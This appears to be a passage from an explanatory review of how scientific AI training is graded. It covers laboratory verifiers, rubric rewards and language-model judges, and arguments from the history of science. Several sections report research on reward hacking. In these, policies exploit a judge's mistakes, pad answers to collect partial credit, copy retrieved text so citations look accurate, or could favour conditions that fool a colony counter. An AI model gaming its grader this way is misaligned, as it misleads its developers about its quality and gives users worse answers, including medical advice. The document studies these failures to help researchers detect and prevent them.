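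TGRT Haber's *Akrep zehrine karşı yapay zeka protein yaptı! Panzehir için umut veren çalışma* reports that a design passed only if it bound consistently in two independent laboratories, reached a set binding strength and showed no detectable binding to an unrelated human protein. These strict criteria should have kept false positives low. Of 60 designs aimed at a single toxin, 11 passed. Only six of the other 151 passed, and none of the designs meant to bind several toxins bound more than one.

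Claude chose its candidates after screening 553,052 protein–toxin pairs by computer, and 92% of the designs tested in the laboratory still failed. If those computer scores had served as a soft verifier in training, they would probably have rewarded many designs that don't work. But the failure rate depends heavily on the task. In the August test, Anthropic's models found binders for 14 of 15 targets, according to the company's *Claude accelerates protein design*, and Horsman gives hit rates of about 22% to 35%.

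Even a perfectly accurate binding test can be the wrong grader for antivenom design. Citrini Research, an investment firm that took part in the scorpion project, claimed in a viral post to have designed an antidote, but nobody had tested whether the proteins neutralise venom in cells or animals. Andreas Hougaard Laustsen-Kiel, an antibody researcher quoted by Infobae, said that finding a good binder is relatively easy and turning it into a medicine is the hard part. Training a model on binding alone would therefore produce better binders, but perhaps without improving the antivenoms.

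### A public test in real laboratories

In November 2026 a start-up and four universities (UNSW in Sydney, the National University of Singapore, EPFL in Lausanne and UC Berkeley) released AI Scientists' Last Exam, or AISLE. *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes it as a shared system for grading models on real experiments. A model submits a recipe or an action, automated equipment carries it out, and the model receives the measurement before choosing the next step.

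The first round covered seven models, two laboratories and 4,079 experiments, with an average of about 11 minutes of machine time each. The organisers kept the tests quick by choosing simple solution chemistry, in which the equipment measures colour or acidity. Most recipe tasks allowed 12 attempts. DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026) gives these results:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Find a recipe with four ingredients, in Sydney | 3 of 54 runs met the strict standard |
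| Find a recipe with eight ingredients | 0 of 54 runs met it |
| Dispense a set amount of sticky resin | Success fell from 86.9% to 32.9% as the resin got thicker |
| Work out a compound's acidity constants from its spectra | The best model passed 12 of 18 tests, the worst 2 |
| Return to the target after a hidden pipetting fault | 12 of 20 runs recovered |
| Reach a target without entering a forbidden range (simulated) | No model passed |

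The pipetting test checks whether a model can detect a change in the equipment, much as a scientist has to detect a batch effect. Claude repeated an old recipe, got a different result and attributed the difference to a change in the system. But it kept mixing old and new data in its calculations and recovered only in the last round. Kimi, a Chinese model, got the same kind of mismatch, attributed it to noise and never recovered.

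AISLE also pairs each laboratory with a digital twin, a simulation that models can practise on and the organisers adjust to match real results. GPT 5.5 scored 90.74 for optimisation in simulation and 16.46 in the laboratory. Some of this gap may come from measurement noise, which makes a strict target harder to meet even if the simulation is accurate on average. Still, a policy trained only in the simulation could score highly there and fail most of the real task.

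### Reading the raw results

Instruments often produce images, which a person or program has to turn into a grade. OpenAI's BioBasicsBench, released on 6 November 2026, tests whether models can do this. OpenAI and the enzyme-design company Ligo built its 100 tasks from real experiments. Models must interpret gels, microscope images, plates of bacterial colonies and instrument readings, spot errors, and decide whether the evidence supports a conclusion.

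DeepTech深科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model, earned 66.7% of the available points at a high reasoning setting, compared with 43.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautioned that a better score doesn't make a model's laboratory judgements reliable. In one task, Astra distinguished two patterns of bands on a gel but matched them to the wrong samples, so it picked the wrong colony. In another, it missed some colonies and counted empty spots as colonies, and its count was about 12% too high.

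If a model like this counted colonies to produce a reward, overcounting every plate by 12% would do no harm, since GRPO's standardisation removes a constant factor. An error that depends on the image is more serious. If the model often mistakes bubbles for colonies, a policy could earn higher rewards by choosing conditions that make bubbles.

### Learning in the prompt and learning in the parameters

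AISLE and Anthropic's protein projects used experiments to evaluate models that were already trained. Other projects send results back to the model so that it can choose better experiments, but this usually doesn't train the model. In OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab*, GPT-5 proposed 8 to 10 reactions per round for copying genes into bacteria. Scientists ran them, counted the colonies and gave the model the best results for the next round. The results went into the prompt, so they did not change the model's parameters.

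This kind of feedback can be very effective. DeepTech深科技 also describes a separate project with Ginkgo Bioworks, in which GPT-5 and an automated laboratory tested more than 36,000 recipes for making proteins without living cells. After six rounds, the cost per unit of protein was about 40% below the previous best under the study's conditions.

The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* describes a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that stores all its results with yeast, including failures, in a database. When glutamate failed to protect yeast from formic acid as the system had predicted, the researchers fed the new data back in. The analysis pointed to another compound, aminoadipate, which gave some protection. The stored results also contradicted a later hypothesis about proline, so the system could give the experiment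 to test it a lower priority.

Removing the past results from the prompt and database, then giving the model a new experimental problem, would show whether it had learned through training or only had access to those results. Its underlying ability stays the same unless its parameters change. ether0, PertMind and PertReason would pass this test because they were trained on recorded measurements, and rbio1 would pass because it was trained on predictions. Neither these models nor those in the Anthropic, OpenAI, Chalmers and AISLE projects learned from new laboratory tests of their own rollouts.

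Several groups want to take that step. AISLE's organisers say they want it to become a training environment. Periodic Labs, founded by former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers, is trying to use data from its own automated laboratories, including failed experiments, to improve its models.

The cheapest way to do this would probably be to train the predictor on each batch of measurements and then train the policy against the predictor. A few hundred experiments could then inform millions of grades. The developer would have to test some designs that the current policy favours, because the policy has had the most chance to inflate their scores.

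## Rubrics and language-model judges for open-ended answers

No program can reliably check a prose answer, such as an explanation of an experiment or a literature review, against an answer key. The simplest grader for these answers is a language-model judge that reads the whole answer and gives it a mark out of ten. It is hard to tell from a single mark why an answer received it, and a policy may learn to raise its marks by writing longer answers or formatting them neatly.

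A rubric replaces a single mark with a list of specific requirements. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) credits Constitutional AI, a 2022 method, with pioneering the use of written principles in training. Constitutional AI applied the same principles to every prompt, whereas rubrics for scientific training usually cover one question each. A language model usually writes these rubrics.

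### From criteria to a reward

For the question "Why does ice float on water?", a rubric might have three criteria:

- The answer states that ice is less dense than liquid water (5 points).
- It explains that hydrogen bonds hold the molecules of ice in an open lattice (3 points).
- It notes that most substances are denser as solids than as liquids (2 points).

A judge reads the answer and returns 1 or 0 for each criterion. The reward is the share of the available points that the answer earns:

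$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and $c_j$ is the judge's verdict on it. Dividing by the total weight puts every reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is. With only one criterion, the formula gives the same 0 or 1 as an ordinary checker.

An answer that meets only the first criterion earns 5/10. An answer that describes the lattice and the behaviour of other substances but never states that ice is less dense earns (3 + 2)/10. Both get 0.5, so GRPO gives them the same advantage even though one explains much more.

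### Rubrics as Rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts. OpenAI models used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. The models labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. Pitfall criteria are worded positively, as in "the response avoids misinformation", so a response earns the points by avoiding the error.

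The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, made 16 attempts at each prompt. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged the attempts in one of two ways. In explicit aggregation, it gave a verdict on each criterion and a program added up the points. In implicit aggregation, it read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10.

Implicit aggregation worked best overall. Compared with training on a judge's mark without a rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than rubrics for each prompt.

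A smaller experiment separates the effect of the rubric from the effect of the reference answer. Its HealthBench scores were:

| What the judge used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone adds about eight points, and together they add twelve. So the rubric is useful, but much of its value can come from the expert knowledge that went into the reference.

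GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in the main HealthBench evaluation, so some of the 31% gain could come from the policy learning to exploit that judge's mistakes. The 7% gain is stronger evidence of better scientific reasoning, because a multiple-choice test leaves little room for a judge's opinion.

### Separating tied answers

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) breaks ties with a method from educational testing. Item response theory estimates a student's ability from which questions the student got right, because some questions are harder and more revealing than others. The method treats each criterion as a test question and each rollout as a student.

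Every criterion gets a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, which measures how sharply the criterion separates good answers from bad ones. An answer of quality $z$ meets it with probability

$$P_j = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. An answer whose quality equals the criterion's difficulty has an even chance of meeting it. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains all the verdicts, which is the one that maximises

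$$\sum_j \Big[c_j \log P_j + (1-c_j)\log(1-P_j)\Big] - \frac{z^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The last term expresses a starting assumption that most answers are near average quality, with variance $\sigma^2$.

In the ice example, suppose the three criteria have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, because almost every answer mentions density but few mention other substances. Let every discrimination and $\sigma^2$ equal 1. The answer that mentions only density then has an estimated quality of about −0.34. The answer that misses density but meets the two harder criteria gets about +0.25, so the two no longer tie and training favours the fuller explanation.

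The order can also reverse. If the five-point criterion has difficulty 1 and discrimination 2, and the other two have difficulty −1 and discrimination 1, the answer that meets only the five-point criterion scores higher, about 0.28 to 0.20.

A small network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from the text of the question and criterion. During training, the algorithm keeps adjusting the network to match the latest verdicts, because criteria become easier as the policy improves.

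This calculation does not use the weights 5, 3 and 2, which is a serious drawback if one criterion matters much more than the rest. For example, if an essential safety warning is easy to include, the method could rank an answer that omits it above one that includes it. The method also assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality. That assumption fails if, say, answers that score higher on thoroughness tend to score lower on brevity.

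Qwen3.5-4B met an average of 1.7 percentage points more criteria across four datasets when trained with the method than with the weighted sum. The differences for two other models were −0.2 and +0.1, and Yazdani and colleagues trained each version only once, so the gain may not be reliable. The reduction in judging is more convincing, because the method stayed within 0.1 points of the fully judged weighted sum when it chose which criteria to judge and used only half of them. This cut the median time per training step by 23.5% to 28.7% on the medical and science data.

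### Reading a finer score from the judge

Judges that give whole-number marks also create ties. A language model assigns a probability to every possible mark before it writes one, but the judge normally outputs only the mark, and the probabilities are lost.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the average of all the possible marks, weighted by their probability. If a judge gives one answer a 50% chance of a 7, a 40% chance of an 8 and a 10% chance of a 6, the average is 7.3. For another answer, the chances of an 8 and a 6 are swapped, and the average is 6.7. A conventional judge would give both answers a 7, the most likely mark.

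The full method also averages over criteria and repeated readings:

$$R = \underset{i,\,n}{\text{mean}}\Big[\sum_m m\,P_{i,n}(m)\Big]$$

Here $P_{i,n}(m)$ is the probability that the judge assigns to mark $m$ on its $n$-th reading of the attempt, with criterion $i$ in mind.

Kwok and colleagues tested the method on Terminal-Bench, a set of computing tasks done by typing commands. A conventional judge gave tied marks to 27% of pairs. When the judge compared a successful attempt with a failed one, finer scoring raised its accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%, and sixteen readings raised it from 74.7% to 77.4%. Combining three criteria gave 78.3% accuracy, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for each criterion alone.

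These gains are modest, and finer scores have a drawback in GRPO, which scales tiny differences between equally good answers up to full-sized advantages, as it does with noise from a laboratory instrument. This may partly explain why the method made GRPO only about 1.1 times as sample-efficient on a mathematics benchmark.

### Giving the final answer its own weight

Many scientific questions need a written explanation but have a definite result. For these, a rubric can check the reasoning while a separate comparison checks the result. *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dr. SCI, a dataset built on this principle. It contains 1,006,701 questions in eight subject categories, of which about 461,000 have answers that a program can check and 545,000 are open-ended. To remove easy questions, the team had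 a 32-billion-parameter model try each question eight times and discarded 413,000 that it always solved.

OpenAI's o3 wrote an average of 14.5 criteria for each open-ended question. The reward adds the final answer as one more item with a large weight:

$$R = \frac{w_{\text{ans}}\, j_{\text{ans}} + \sum_i w_i j_i}{w_{\text{ans}} + \sum_i w_i}$$

Here $j_{\text{ans}}$ is 1 if the final answer matches the reference, and each $j_i$ is the verdict on an ordinary criterion. Chen and colleagues claim that good marks on the rubric cannot make up for a wrong final answer. This is strictly true only if the final answer weighs more than all the ordinary criteria combined. With a weight of 10 for the answer and a total of 8 for the ordinary criteria, a wrong answer with perfect reasoning scores 0.44, and a right answer with none of the required reasoning scores 0.56. If the answer's weight fell to 6,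 the wrong answer would score higher.

The team compared several rewards from the same starting model. GPQA-General contains the GPQA-Diamond questions rewritten without answer options.

| Reward | Training questions | GPQA-Diamond | GPQA-General |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | none | 47.5 | 16.3 |
| Exact checks | 100,000 checkable | 52.4 | 20.8 |
| One yes-or-no verdict from a judge | 100,000 open-ended | 42.7 | 9.8 |
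| Weighted sum, as in Rubrics as Rewards | 100,000 open-ended | 48.7 | 18.7 |
| Rubric plus final answer | 100,000 open-ended | 50.8 | 23.6 |
| Exact checks, and rubric plus final answer | 100,000 checkable and 53,000 open-ended | 54.2 | 24.9 |

Training with a single verdict made the model worse, which Chen and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. Their judge was a 4-billion-parameter model with reasoning turned off, so a stronger judge might have avoided the collapse. The ordinary weighted sum helped a little but encouraged long answers that earned partial credit. Adding the final answer raised the score on the open-ended test by another 4.9 points, which is good evidence that a rubric should include a check of the result whenever there is one.

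### Rubrics that change during training

A fixed rubric can miss problems that appear only after training has started. DR Tulu is an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and scientific papers and writes long reports with citations. The rubrics used to train it changed as the model changed.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) first ran a web search for most questions and had GPT-4.1 write criteria from the results. These criteria stayed in use throughout training. At each training step, GPT-4.1 also read all of the policy's attempts at a question, along with the retrieved documents, and proposed new criteria. Some rewarded useful facts found in one attempt. Others penalised bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look accurate.

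To stop the list from growing indefinitely, a program drops any of these newer criteria that gives every attempt the same score and keeps those whose scores vary most. Dropping a criterion that every attempt meets doesn't change that group's advantages, because the criterion adds the same amount to every reward. But if the policy later stops meeting it, nothing will penalise this until GPT-4.1 proposes the criterion again. Scores can also vary widely because a criterion is ambiguous and the judge applies it inconsistently.

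| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific literature questions (SQAv2) | 72.3 | 88.3 |
| HealthBench | 38.1 | 52.8 |
| ResearchQA | 68.5 | 75.7 |
| General research reports (DeepResearchBench) | 39.0 | 45.4 |

The average rose from 53.9 to 65.6, slightly above the 64.9 of OpenAI's much more expensive Deep Research system. The final run took 27,000 GPU hours. Training also rewarded good formatting, searching and citation, so the before-and-after comparison can't show how much the changing rubrics contributed. All four benchmarks also use rubrics, and training on rubrics may improve a policy's scores more than its answers.

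### Learning the judge's mistakes

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a rising score comes from the judge's mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models from different companies then graded the same answers against the same rubrics. This panel agreed with human experts about as much as the experts agreed with each other.

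The main measure, the exploitation rate, is the weighted share of newly satisfied criteria that all three panel members reject. A criterion is newly satisfied if the training judge has just begun to credit the policy with meeting it. If the judge newly credits 100 criteria of equal weight and all three panel members reject 65 of them, the rate is 65%. Requiring all three to reject a criterion makes the estimate cautious.

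With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The training reward kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off. The medical policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the exploitation rates stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36.0% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 34.6%, it gave credit for something the answer never stated, as a judge would if it passed the second ice answer on density because the lattice implies it. In the remaining 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges, although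 GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes.

A panel of frontier models is expensive, so the team also looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how probable those answers would have been without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big[\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\big]$$

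Each $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to answer as though it had seen the rubric. Within each run, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. A developer could stop training when the gap stops shrinking, whereas the judge's own reward did not indicate when to stop.

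A different problem remained even with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. After medical training, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's completeness rose by 1.07, but its factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. In science, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons without rubrics.

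The likely cause is that rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria for including something and 8.6% to criteria for avoiding faults or being correct. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should mention, but not every way it might be wrong or padded.

### Grouping criteria so that points cannot be traded

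Adding up points lets a policy make up for one serious omission with several easy extras. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests whether this is the cause by training Qwen3-4B on the same medical criteria with different ways of combining them. It measures coverage with the usual HealthBench score, and appropriateness with separate criteria that doctors wrote and that were not used in training. Those criteria cover decisions such as whether an answer clearly tells someone to seek emergency help.

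With the weighted sum, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0 and answers became four times as long. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the doctors' criteria for that case.

The proposed repair, ProRubric, puts related criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them:

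$$\tilde{s}_k = \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$. In the ice example, the density and lattice criteria could form an eight-point group, and the comparison to other substances could form its own group. An answer that mentions only density would then earn nothing, one that includes only the lattice and the comparison would earn 0.2, and a full explanation would earn 1. ProRubric also adds a failure clause to each group, which cancels the group's credit if the answer has a serious fault, such as delaying urgent care.

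| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Original criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Original criteria, one overall mark | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Shorter answers and new weights barely helped. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model restored appropriateness only by stopping the policy from learning. Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the loss, and giving a single mark for the whole rubric did slightly better. This fits the earlier success of implicit aggregation in Rubrics as Rewards. Even ProRubric stayed 17 points below the untrained model. Rubric points still add up across groups, so the policy can gain by adding material.

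Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the loss to incomplete rubrics, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to adding up the points. Both seem to matter, because changing only how the points are combined recovers just part of the loss, and no way of combining them can penalise a fault that the rubric never mentions.

In science, appropriateness fell by 11.2 points. Grouping the original criteria or using a single overall score recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. Scientific criteria often require a real derivation, so naming the right terms raises the score little. However, the policy can still pad its answers with correct but unrequested material. The evidence on overall quality is also much weaker in science. When two judges compared answers without rubrics, one preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs and the other in 90.3%.

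Developers can look for the problem before training by editing sample answers and measuring how the reward changes. In 300 medical cases, naming an extra item without analysing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. With ProRubric, the first edit raised the reward by 2.2 points and the second lowered it by 2.2. Recommending a needless high-risk test barely lowered the weighted-sum reward, but lowered the ProRubric reward by 5.8 points.

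### Is training on checkable tasks enough?

Developers could avoid these problems if training on checkable tasks also improved open-ended answers. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how far such gains carry over in *Where and What to Reward?* They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, varying the kind of prompt and reward. Checkers or a small matcher graded answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions. A model trained to predict human preferences scored open-ended conversation without a rubric or reference answer.

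| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics with a checker | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Conversation with a preference model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on checkable questions improved conversation a great deal, but much less than training on conversation did. The model trained on conversation did nearly as well at mathematics as the one trained on checkable questions. More checkable questions probably wouldn't close the gap in conversation, since General-Reasoner-4B trained on 46 times as many and scored 30.3 and 65.0 on the conversation tests. A second judge gave all the models lower scores but still ranked the conversation-trained model first.

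On GPQA-Diamond, mathematics training left the score at 43.4%, training on checkable general questions lowered it to 38.9%, and conversation training raised it to 49.0%. The test has only 198 questions and each model answered each question once, so these gaps could be partly luck.

Dr. SCI offers a more direct test for science. Training with exact checks alone raised the open-ended score from 16.3 to 20.8. This was about half the gain from combining checks with rubrics, although the combined run used 50% more questions. Checkable tasks are therefore a good base for open-ended scientific training, but the best result also needed rubrics. The open-ended questions in that test have known answers, unlike the task of writing a research plan.

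## Scientific ideas whose merit shows only years later

A new theory has no answer key when someone proposes it, and researchers disagree about how much this limits reinforcement learning in science.

Narayanan and colleagues think the method suits science well. Their solubility example is an inverse problem, in which a scientist starts with a desired property and has to find something that has it. Such problems are common in the physical sciences. Scientific work also requires habits that reasoning models already show, such as splitting a problem into parts and working backwards from the goal.

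Dwarkesh Patel takes the opposite view in the 2026 essay that gave the example of Aristarchus, which he wrote after *Michael Nielsen*, his interview with the quantum-computing pioneer. He argues that many theories fit any given experiment, and that scientists may have to choose between them decades or centuries before a decisive test exists. He is responding to the common inference that AI should be unusually good at science because AI does best where checking is quick and science is checkable.

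### When the better theory scores worse

In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus published a system in which the Earth and the other planets go round the Sun. In Ptolemy's much older system, the Earth stood still and the planets moved round it. A checker that scored the two systems on their predictions of planetary positions would not have favoured Copernicus. Patel says Copernicus's predictions were worse than Ptolemy's. The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, says they were no better until Johannes Kepler drastically revised the system, more than sixty years after Copernicus's death.

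A preference for simple theories would not have settled the matter either. Ptolemy had used the equant, an off-centre point around which a planet's motion was uniform. Copernicus disliked it and replaced it with extra circles, so his full system had more circles than Ptolemy's (Schuster, 2020). Calculating a planet's position took about as much work in either system. Copernicus's account was simpler only for broad features, such as why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, which he explained with one circle per planet where Ptolemy needed two.

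Kuhn lists five standard marks of a good theory: accuracy, consistency with other accepted theories, scope, simplicity, and fruitfulness (leading to new findings). A judge using these as a rubric in 1543 could have ranked either Ptolemy's system or Copernicus's first, depending on the weights. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because a stationary Earth was part of the accepted explanation of why stones fall. Simplicity favoured Copernicus in only one sense. Fruitfulness now looks like Copernicus's strongest point, but a judge could not have scored it yet.

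The old objection to Aristarchus, that nobody could see the stars shift, also counted against Copernicus until Bessel measured this shift, called parallax, in 1838. For almost three centuries, a checker based on parallax would have rejected the right theory every time, and repeating the observation would not have helped. Galileo's observation of the phases of Venus in 1610 counted against Ptolemy, but it could not separate Copernicus from Tycho Brahe, in whose system the planets circled the Sun and the Sun circled the Earth. Patel says strict falsification would have kept Brahe's system alive until 1838. That date is a little too late, because James Bradley's discovery of the aberration of starlight in the 1720s was already direct evidence that the Earth moves. Still, astronomers chose between the two systems long before Bessel measured parallax.

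The searches for Neptune and Vulcan show that the same reasoning can succeed in one case and fail in another. Uranus deviated from the path that Newton's theory predicted, so Urbain Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet and calculated its orbit. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune almost exactly where he said it would be. Mercury's orbit also deviated from the Newtonian prediction, rotating an extra 43 arcseconds per century, and astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, which they named Vulcan. Vulcan does not exist, and Albert Einstein's general relativity explained the discrepancy in 1915.

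Most anomalies turn out to have ordinary causes. In Patel's interview, Nielsen gives the example of the Pioneer spacecraft, which were slightly off their predicted positions. The accepted explanation is that they radiated slightly more heat in one direction. Nielsen roughly guesses that 99.9% of apparent exceptions to a theory end this way. If so, a policy that always proposed an ordinary cause would be right 99.9% of the time, and training it on past anomalies would teach it never to propose a new theory such as general relativity.

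Better measurements can even lower the score of a good idea. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of the elements are whole numbers, on a scale where hydrogen is 1. Most measured weights came close, but chlorine was 35.5. His followers first blamed impurities that no chemical reaction could remove. Then they allowed weights to be multiples of a fraction such as one half, which fit chlorine until finer measurements gave 35.46. Chemists took most of a century to find out that chlorine is a mixture of two isotopes, which are atoms that behave alike chemically but have different weights, in this case close to 35 and 37. About 76% are the lighter kind, so the average weight is 0.76 × 35 + 0.24 × 37 ≈ 35.5.

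### Progressive and degenerating research programmes

Patel borrows his explanation of these cases from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. A theory rarely predicts anything by itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains, Newton's laws do not tell an astronomer what to expect in the night sky until she adds assumptions about the masses, positions and speeds of the planets. Call the laws $H$, the added assumptions $A$ and the predicted observation $O$. Then

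$$(H \land A) \Rightarrow O, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \neg O \Rightarrow (\neg H \lor \neg A)$$

A failed prediction shows that the laws or the assumptions are wrong, but not which. Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit because astronomers hadn't accounted for Neptune, which was still undiscovered. Mercury's orbit also differed from predictions, but there the error was in Newton's law of gravity.

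Lakatos thought that scientists are right to protect a "hard core" of central claims and adjust the assumptions around it. He therefore judged whole research programmes, each a series of theories that share a hard core. A programme is progressive if its adjustments predict unexpected facts and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if the adjustments only explain away failures. The discovery of Neptune was a success for the Newtonian programme. When nobody could find Vulcan, a Newtonian could still have said that the planet was too small to see, or that dust was hiding it. Finding the planet or the dust would have been another success, so nobody could tell in advance that these adjustments would fail. A degenerating programme can also recover.

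A grader that counts a programme's successful new predictions would give every young programme a score close to zero, and would have scored Prout's badly for decades. Patel concludes that developers can't easily train a model to make big conceptual breakthroughs. He also thinks that a community of AI scientists would need members with different and stubborn preferences, so that some keep working on neglected ideas. Training every model against the same grader would probably make such variety harder to maintain, because it pushes them all towards the same preferences.

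### Where quick checks still work

All of Patel's cases involve a choice between theories, but much scientific work does not. A chemist who wants a soluble molecule can measure whether it dissolves without knowing which theory of solubility will be accepted. Someone who re-runs an analysis can find a coding error the same day. Patel accepts this distinction in the interview, separating local problems in well-understood fields, such as how a protein folds, from discovering general relativity.

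Even the local problems may be easy to check only because someone has already paid for the answers. Nielsen makes this point about AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. It relied on about 180,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over decades at a cost of several billion dollars, or tens of thousands of dollars per structure. Narayanan and colleagues are right that many scientific answers are easier to assess than to find, but assessing them can still be very expensive.

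The historical cases also don't prove that a model must be rewarded for breakthroughs to make one. Einstein learned physics from problems with known answers. A model might likewise learn skills on checkable tasks and use them on a question nobody can check. How far such skills carry over is an open empirical question, and the Dr. SCI experiments measured gains only on written answers to questions experts could already answer.

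### Raising a score without finding the idea

A fast and exact score can still lead a search away from an important discovery. Falck, Sabri and colleagues argue in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) that agents working to raise their score on a fixed benchmark tend to find innovations that do not generalise. They cite the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who hold that almost none of the prerequisites for a great invention came from people who had that invention in mind. Vacuum tubes, for instance, were used in radio long before anyone built an electronic computer with them. An engineer who judged every component by how well it could calculate would have had little reason to develop them.

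Patel and Nielsen discuss a hypothetical model trained in 1500 to predict the positions of the planets. It could keep reducing its error by adding epicycles, whereas moving the Sun to the centre would not reduce the error at first. Nielsen suggests that demanding ever simpler explanations might eventually force the change. Patel doubts that ordinary training would produce it, because the Sun-centred system is better as a whole but not more accurate at the moment of the switch.

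Falck and colleagues state their objection in a review of earlier work and do not test it. They accept as exceptions FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google DeepMind systems that search for better programs, which produced valuable results on problems where a higher score required a new insight. The objection is also weak when the score is the goal, as it is for someone who just wants a faster algorithm. Training on a huge variety of generated tasks might help elsewhere, although Falck and colleagues expect the same problem to reappear eventually in whatever generates the tasks. They chose to train their agent to replicate papers, as a step towards open research.

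### Citations as a reward

Scientists often agree on a theory before the decisive experiment. Hendrik Lorentz had the equations of special relativity before Einstein, but thought they described the effects of moving through an invisible medium, the ether. Physicists had largely adopted Einstein's interpretation by about 1940, when measurements of short-lived particles called muons made Lorentz's much harder to defend. If experts can anticipate experimental results, a developer could try to use their opinion as a reward. A model trained on records of how scientists received older papers can estimate how they would receive a new idea.

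Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, did this with citations. From 2.1 million papers they made 720,341 pairs, each with two papers from the same field and period, one of which had far more citations. A model called Scientific Judge read the titles and abstracts and picked the paper it expected to have more citations, and GRPO rewarded correct choices. In the tests, the model saw each pair in both orders and had to be right both times, so random guessing would score about 25%. The results for the 30-billion-parameter version were:

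| What the judge had to predict | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| More citations, papers from the training period | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| More citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Higher reviewer scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| More online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| More citations in physics, after training on computer science only | 64.4% | 70.9% |

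Accuracy also rose by 8 to 12 points on pairs linked to the same professor and on pairs with closely matched topics, so Scientific Judge had learned more than which research groups are famous and which subjects are fashionable. However, papers from 2025 had little time to collect citations, so the test on them measures early popularity and can't show whether the model would recognise an idea like Prout's.

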